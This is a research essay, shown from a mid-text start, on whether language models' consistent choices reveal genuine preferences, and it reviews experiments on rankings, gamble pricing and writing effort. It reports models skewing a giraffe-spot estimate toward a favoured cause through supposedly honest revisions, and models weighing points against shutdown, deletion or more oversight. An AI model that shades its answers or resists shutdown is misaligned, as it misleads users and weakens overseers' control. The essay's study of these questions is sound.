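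All seven models are open, so for those that answer without reasoning, researchers can read the label probabilities and avoid sampling error. For the others, they could ask for a complete ranking of w, x, y and z at the end of each reasoning text. If a model alternates between wxyz and yzwx, each ranking should place both adults above both children or both below them. If the noise is independent, some rankings should place one adult above the children and the other below them. Writing out a list might make the answers more orderly, so the researchers would also have to check that the rankings reproduce the percentages found when each pair was presented separately.

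## When consistent choices count as a preference

Suppose a language model's choices fit one ranking, whatever the wording or order of the questions. To conclude that the model prefers the options at the top, we need a longer argument:

1. The system's choices fit a ranking.
2. The ranking stays the same when irrelevant features of the question change.
3. The ranking carries over to other ways of asking, such as setting prices.
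4. The ranking guides what the system does when nobody is asking it to choose.
5. Therefore, the system has a preference.

The fact that choices fit a ranking is weak evidence of a preference. Choices made by flipping a fair coin fit a mixture of rankings, and a program that always picks the first option fits a single ranking if the options always appear in the same order. Requiring choices to stay the same when irrelevant features change excludes that program, but only if the researcher has decided which features, such as order, are irrelevant.

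It can be difficult to tell whether a consistent choice reflects a preference about the options themselves. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose among several acceptable answers to subjective questions, such as what to name a child. They identified 29 features of the answers, including length, alphabetical order and sound, and found that models tend to have strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them. Suppose a model always picks the name that comes first in the alphabet. If it is naming a child, this is an odd preference, but it is about the options themselves, since the options are names. If it is choosing between charities, the same habit would make it switch whenever the charities swapped names, so its ranking of the charities would fail the stability requirement.

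### Rankings that depend on the answer format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave stable answers to 180 survey questions with four-point scales. They changed only the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys, which was 0.114 with answers rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

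The models also rated 600 pairs of cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions, and so did casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Khan and colleagues consider these roles irrelevant to the quality of a letter, but an applicant and an employer may reasonably want different things from a letter, so the effect of the roles is weaker evidence of instability.

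Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. In their best-known result, Khan and colleagues examined this finding by comparing all pairs of 11 countries in both directions. GPT-4o favoured some countries on a four-point scale without a neutral answer, but chose "No preference" every time on a five-point scale that included it.

GPT-4o's ranking of countries disappears when a neutral answer is also allowed. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that the forced-choice format creates the apparent preference. However, an indifferent chooser should not favour particular countries even when forced to choose, once position bias has cancelled out. GPT-4o may have a weak leaning that the neutral answer hides, or its training may have taught it to call all lives equal whenever it can. The ranking still describes what GPT-4o does when it has to pick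 a country.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing another higher

Someone who prefers one gamble to another should also ask a higher price for it. In the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often don't. For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 are both worth $8 on average, but someone may choose the first and still demand more money to give up the second.

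Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 showed the same reversal in a preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls. The main part used 28 pairs of gambles. The models were asked in separate calls which gamble they preferred and at what price they would sell each one. They answered each question ten times at the lowest and highest reasoning settings.

Since each answer comes from a separate call, random variation alone will produce some disagreement. Let c be the share of choices that favour the safer gamble, and v the probability that the model prices the safer gamble higher, with ties split evenly. The rate of inconsistency is then

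c(1 − v) + (1 − c)v

If c and v are both one half, the rate is 50%, even though choices and prices agree on average. The observed rates were 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting and 30.7% at the highest. These rates alone would prove very little.

The experiment therefore also included a lower bound, |c − v|, which is the least disagreement possible under any pairing of the choices and prices. It averaged 34.2% at the lowest setting and 27.1% at the highest. Chance can inflate this figure too, because with ten answers per question, c and v typically differ by about 0.15 even if both are truly one half.

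The direction of the disagreements is better evidence. At the lowest setting, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 38.9% of comparisons, and did the opposite in 9.5%. The difference, 29.4 percentage points, equals the average of c − v. Sampling noise does not bias this average, because it is as likely to lower c − v as to raise it. The difference was still 20.1 points at the highest setting, so the models' choices and prices do favour different gambles.

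This may happen because choosing between gambles draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing them draws attention to the prize. The models may also have learned the pattern from published examples of the human experiment. Either way, requiring preferences to always carry over from choices to prices would be too demanding, since it would imply that people have no preferences between such gambles. Requiring agreement when one option is clearly better is more reasonable, and the models were rarely inconsistent on the test pairs where one gamble was better in every respect.

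### From single tasks to sequences

In another experiment, a researcher asked GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 which of two tasks they wanted to do. Five tasks were harmless, such as writing a poem, and five were harmful, such as planning the sabotage of nuclear plants. The other two were "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The researcher fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the choices, with "Do nothing" fixed at zero. Each task's score had the same sign for both models and in both reply formats, free text and structured output, but the size of the scores differed substantially.

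The models then chose between sequences of two tasks. A sequence's score correlated with the sum of its two task scores, so the ranking carried over to some extent. Any system that avoids harmful requests would show such a correlation, however, which weakens this evidence. Haiku also ranked doing nothing below many single tasks but above sequences of those same tasks. Adding up the task scores would not predict this, but the choices may still be consistent, since someone may gladly do either of two chores and still refuse to do both.

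Preferences can also fail to carry over from questionnaires to games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much weight models gave to a partner's payoff and to the environment. Both weights were lower in strategic games than in standard preference questions, and the drop in the environmental weight was substantial for every model. Predictions based on the questionnaire would therefore overestimate how generously these models play.

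### Ranking cities and predicting people

Consistent choices are not enough to show a preference. A program that compares cities by looking up their populations would pass every test described so far. Its answers would always agree, whether it compared pairs, sorted a list or estimated numbers, while some language models are inconsistent even on factual rankings. But the program does not prefer Tokyo to Osaka. It picks Tokyo when asked which city has more people and Osaka when asked which has fewer, so the question determines which end of the ranking it picks. A system with a preference would favour one end without such an instruction.

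A system that predicts what people would choose is harder to classify, because it can answer questions about preferences directly. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories came from 28 templates, with details such as income and age at death randomly varied. The analysis covered 29,748 choices by 2,907 people.

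| | People | GPT-5.4, direct answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Estimated share of random answers | 30% | 9% | 6% |
| Estimated rate of inferring the majority's preference | | 86% | 92% |

People chose each story about equally often, so the correlation between two people's choices is the share of pairs on which they agree (61%) minus the share on which they disagree (39%), or 0.22. GPT-5.4 predicts a person's choice better than another person's choice does. In the fitted model, people answer at random 30% of the time, GPT-5.4 answers at random 9% of the time, and 20% of people truly disagree with the majority. Even if GPT-5.4 always picked the majority's preference when not answering at random, its direct answers would therefore have a correlation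 of only 0.38 with a person's choices. This is 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.60, where 0.60 is the 80% who agree with the majority minus the 20% who do not.

These results show that GPT-5.4's choices reflect knowledge of human preferences. Abdel Haq and colleagues collected the model's answers before they published the human ones, so it could not have copied them. They claim only that its choices carry information about people's preferences. Their prompt told the model to act as a member of the population, so its high consistency is not evidence that it wants a long life or a good income. A forecaster who knows what most people want will also make the same forecast each time.

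The differences between GPT-5.4's choices and people's are also hard to interpret. After reasoning, the model valued longevity, relative to income, more than twice as highly as people did. Either a value of its own or a wrong prediction of people's choices could produce this result.

Researchers could learn more by varying the person GPT-5.4 is told to be. If it is only predicting, its choices should follow the description. If it also has a preference, that preference should shift its answers in the same direction for every person. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave it each respondent's age, gender and family situation, and in another version also their answers to eight questions about attitudes. Neither change meaningfully improved its predictions. GPT-5.4 may have been unable to use the details, or it may have applied one set of values to everyone. Even a consistent shift could be a consistent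 forecasting error, so the choices alone cannot show whether GPT-5.4 has a preference.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they rank highly?

Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether rankings guide behaviour in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. After fitting scores to the choices of seven models, they had each model write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three language-model judges compared the two texts without seeing the outcomes.

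Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would detect the difference. The table leaves out ties.

| Prompt tested | Compared with | Wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
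| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the effort instruction helped in 25. The interval is consistent with a small effect, but not with one close to the size of the effort instruction's. Larger gaps between the two outcomes' scores did not produce more wins, and letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The effort instruction easily beat the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve, but highly ranked outcomes did not beat that prompt.

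Critics suggested in an online discussion that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes had changed the models' writing even when the kind of prompt stayed the same, and that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The first reply doesn't settle the question, because a model trained to avoid helping with harm might avoid it even in an obvious fiction. Another critic asked how people would behave in the same situation. Ackerman agreed that a human comparison would be useful but said it was beyond the project's scope and budget. Without one, we don't know whether a person who cares about pandas would write a better essay on an unrelated topic to help them.

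A third critic pointed to *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), which compared models' reports of how motivated they were by a task with their choices, effort and performance. Ackerman answered that a model's report of how much it likes a task may really be a prediction of how well it will do. His experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the outcome.

The result for harmful outcomes casts some doubt on the conclusion that rankings have no effect on behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes for being generally harmful, without using the models' rankings, but the models would presumably rank them very low. Preferred outcomes had a significant advantage only at the largest score gaps, and Ackerman noted that this seemed to come from worse writing for policies the models ranked low. The models may therefore put less effort into outcomes they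 rank low without putting more into those they rank high.

### Where rankings do affect behaviour

Some other kinds of behaviour follow models' preferences more closely. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that all five models it tested gave donation advice in line with their stated preferences, and refused more often to recommend donations to entities they liked less. Two models answered reading questions slightly more accurately when this benefited an entity they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no significant difference. The study found no sign that preferences affected performance on complex, multi-step tasks.

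Advice about donations is close to the original choice question because the model judges the options in both cases. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for the influence of values on answers that should have nothing to do with them. In one task, a user asked how many spots there are on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that benefited the good cause. In one example, the summary of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning began at 54 million and went through several supposedly honest revisions before reaching 36 million, just below the 40 million threshold.

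Betley and colleagues inferred the models' moral values from the same estimates those values are supposed to explain, so this task does not test whether a separately measured ranking guides behaviour. They tested this in another task, first asking models which leisure activities they preferred and then, in a separate context, asking them to pick at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often picked the activity they preferred, even when they had a clock they could use to choose randomly. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

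Zhou and Ackerman conclude that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern. Their result supports this for writing quality, but a preference that changes advice, refusals or estimates could matter even if it never makes a model work harder. Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue these values in every context.

### Trading points against shutdown

A preference should also respond to how much is at stake. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The models were told to maximise their points, but picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as reduced computing power, more human oversight, shutdown or deletion. The penalty's intensity ranged from 0 to 10, and each model answered 50 times at each level. In another version, picking 2 earned the model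 free time.

The intensity had a statistically significant effect in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues classified only five combinations (10.4%) as meaningfully coherent, 17 as weak and 26 as showing no trade-off. To test whether models avoided shutdown only to keep earning points, they added a sentence saying this was the final round. The results did not fit a purely strategic explanation.

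The 10.4% figure probably understates how orderly the choices were. Choices counted as coherent only if the share of answers for the model's main choice moved in one direction across all 11 levels. Even if a model's true probability of picking 3 fell steadily from 95% to 5%, random variation with 50 answers per level would produce a reversal about three times out of four. Claude Sonnet 4.5's response to capability restrictions counts as weak, although its choice rates changed by 100 percentage points.

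The combinations without a trade-off are not necessarily incoherent either. Claude Opus 4.1's choices did not change with the level of oversight, which is consistent with a fixed ranking. They give no sign that it cares about oversight, but a model simply following the instruction to maximise points would make the same choices.

### A pattern in choices or a cause of them

How these results bear on preference depends on what a preference is. On one view, it is a pattern in a system's choices that lets us predict more of them. Economists who estimate preferences from choices often work this way, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a similar account of beliefs and desires. Abdel Haq and colleagues put quotation marks around "preference" when they use it for an estimate that makes sense of GPT-5.4's choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* likewise estimates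 the costs that best explain models' decisions about medical diagnoses. It found some coherence in many models, although they were poor at describing their own objectives. On the pattern view, a model's poor description of its objectives doesn't count against its having a preference, because the preference is the pattern in its decisions.

This view has the advantage of treating people and machines alike, since we say that a friend prefers tea without examining her brain. One objection is that it makes preferences too easy to have, as the city program shows. Its defenders can answer that a preference must predict behaviour better than simpler descriptions do. "It answers questions about population" predicts everything the program does, while "it prefers large cities" makes the wrong prediction when someone asks for the smaller one. Similarly, if GPT-5.4's choices between lives change to fit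 whatever person the prompt describes, "it predicts people" is the better description.

On the other view, a preference is an inner state that ranks outcomes and, together with information about what leads to them, causes the system to act. Zhou and Ackerman reason similarly when they distinguish a ranking from a motive. Suppose a program stores an answer for every pair of outcomes in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. It could copy a language model's choices exactly, but nothing in it would rank the outcomes or cause it to pursue them. Supporters of the pattern view can reply that the program would fail on any new outcome.

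The causal view also has a difficulty, because it is hard to say what a state must cause to count as a preference. A thermostat has an inner state that makes it turn on the heating, yet few people think it wants the room to be warm. And a real preference need not affect everything, since people who want to be healthy often skip exercise. So finding no effect on essays is evidence against a motive, but not proof that there is none.

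| Evidence | If a preference is a pattern | If a preference is an inner cause |
|---|---|---|
| Scores predict new choices of the same kind | Enough for a narrow preference | Shows a ranking, but not a motive |
| Choices and prices favour different gambles | No single preference covers both | Counts against one state behind both |
| Preferences predict advice and refusals | The preference extends further | Supports a motive, unless role-play explains it |
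| Preferred outcomes do not improve writing | Limits what the preference predicts | Counts against a motive for writing well |
| Changing an inner state shifts choices and actions together | Matters only if it improves prediction | The most direct support |

The experiment in the last row would be possible with open models. *Sparks of Rationality* shifted a small model's choices by altering its internal states, but that does not show that those states represent the value of an outcome. Researchers would first have to find a state that tracks how highly the model ranks an outcome, such as saving pandas, and then strengthen it. If the state is a preference in the causal sense, the model should choose pandas more often, give up more to save them, and shift its giraffe estimate when the bet would benefit pandas. If only its answers to the choice questions changed, the researchers would have found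 part of the mechanism that produces those answers, much like the stored populations in the city program.
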